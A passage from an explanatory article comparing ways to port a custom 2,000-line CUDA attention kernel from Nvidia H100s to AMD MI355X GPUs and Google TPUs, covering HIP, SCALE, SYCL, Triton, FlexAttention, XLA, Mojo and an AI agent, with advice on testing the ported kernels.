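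Cheap porting is therefore most attractive to a company like Anthropic, which runs a few models on a great many chips and can afford separate kernels for each type of chip. A company with many models and a modest computing bill has more to gain from shared code. But because agents make porting cheaper, even that company should be willing to spend less on a common language and accept less dependence on the language's owner.

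### Moving one attention kernel to AMD GPUs and TPUs

Suppose a team serves a language model with vLLM on Nvidia's H100s. Most of the model is ordinary PyTorch, but the team wrote its own attention kernel in 2,000 lines of CUDA C++ to skip parts of the text the model doesn't need. The kernel relies on threads running in groups of 32, queues several loads in advance, and contains PTX for the H100's matrix instructions. The team also wants to use AMD's MI355X and Google's TPUs.

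An attention kernel can keep the same basic algorithm on any of these chips. Attention gives every pair of tokens a score, and at 16 bits per score, a text of 32,768 tokens needs 2.1 GB for each of the model's attention heads, which do this calculation in parallel. The kernel avoids storing all the scores by working through the text in blocks and keeping a running maximum and a running total instead. But the way it loads and multiplies the blocks will have to change.

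**HIP.** A conversion tool can handle the code that reserves memory and launches the kernel. The team has to replace the PTX with AMD's matrix instructions and correct every step that assumes threads run in groups of 32. It also has to shorten the queue of loads, because each of the MI355X's processing units has 160 KB of fast memory, less than the H100's. It should probably change the schedule too, since Hu and colleagues found that Nvidia's usual one is slower on this AMD chip. The team keeps its CUDA kernel for the H100 and gets the best chance of full speed on AMD, but it has to maintain two kernels and still has none for TPUs.

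**ZLUDA and SCALE.** ZLUDA won't work here because it doesn't support the MI355X. SCALE does, and ideally the team would just recompile. But Spectral Compute's release notes up to February 2026 list only matrix instructions that predate the H100, so the team would probably have to write a version for older Nvidia GPUs first. If the kernel multiplies 8-bit floating-point numbers, the team may have to wait for SCALE to add support. The biggest risk is that the code would run slowly, because it would still be organized around Nvidia's memory. SCALE also doesn't support TPUs.

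**SYCL.** SYCLomatic might convert most of the files, but it would very likely leave the matrix instructions, which are the hardest part. The team would gain access to Intel's GPUs, which it didn't ask for, and would still need another kernel for TPUs. SYCL makes more sense for a team that already uses it.

**Triton.** The team rewrites the kernel as perhaps a few hundred lines of Python, which compile for both Nvidia and AMD. It can keep the CUDA version for the H100 if that is faster. The main danger is that the kernel runs slowly on AMD and nobody can fix it without changing Triton's compiler. The team needs a separate kernel for TPUs, most likely in Pallas.

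**PyTorch and OpenXLA.** The team may be able to delete its custom kernel. PyTorch's FlexAttention lets developers describe in a few lines of Python which pairs of tokens to skip, then generates a Triton kernel for the GPU. The team should try this first on AMD. For TPUs, it could write the attention as ordinary PyTorch operations and let Google's backend compile them with XLA. That should give the right answer and makes a good test, but the compiler may create the full 2.1 GB of scores for each head, so it will only be practical for short texts. For long texts, the team would still need to write a Pallas kernel or adapt one of vLLM's.

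With Modular, the team rewrites the kernel in Mojo, sharing the algorithm's code across chips and writing separate code for each chip's matrix instructions. It doesn't have to move the whole model to MAX, because developers can call Mojo operations from PyTorch. It would want to check the kernel's speed on AMD early, because Mojo's own attention kernel was slow in Hu and colleagues' test. It can't yet plan on using the same kernel on TPUs, because Modular hadn't released TPU support by late October 2026. It would also depend on Qualcomm to keep supporting both AMD's and Google's chips.

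The team can give **an AI agent** the CUDA kernel, a slow but correct PyTorch version, and access to both new chips. The agent writes one kernel in HIP or Triton for the MI355X and another in Pallas for TPUs, leaving the CUDA version unchanged. The team works on the tests instead, which should include negative and very small numbers, texts whose length isn't a multiple of the block size, and texts near the model's length limit. Attention takes a weighted average of stored values, so if every value is set to one, every output must be one. A kernel that skips part of its work will often fail that check, but one with the wrong weights can still pass, so the team also has to compare ordinary outputs with the slow version's. The remaining risk is a fault that appears only in production, in code that nobody on the team wrote.

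For a single kernel and two new chips, the agent is probably the cheapest choice, though the team could quickly try FlexAttention first on AMD. If the team had 50 such kernels and changed them every month, it would have much more reason to share Triton or Mojo source between Nvidia and AMD. It would need separate kernels for TPUs either way, at least until Modular releases TPU support.
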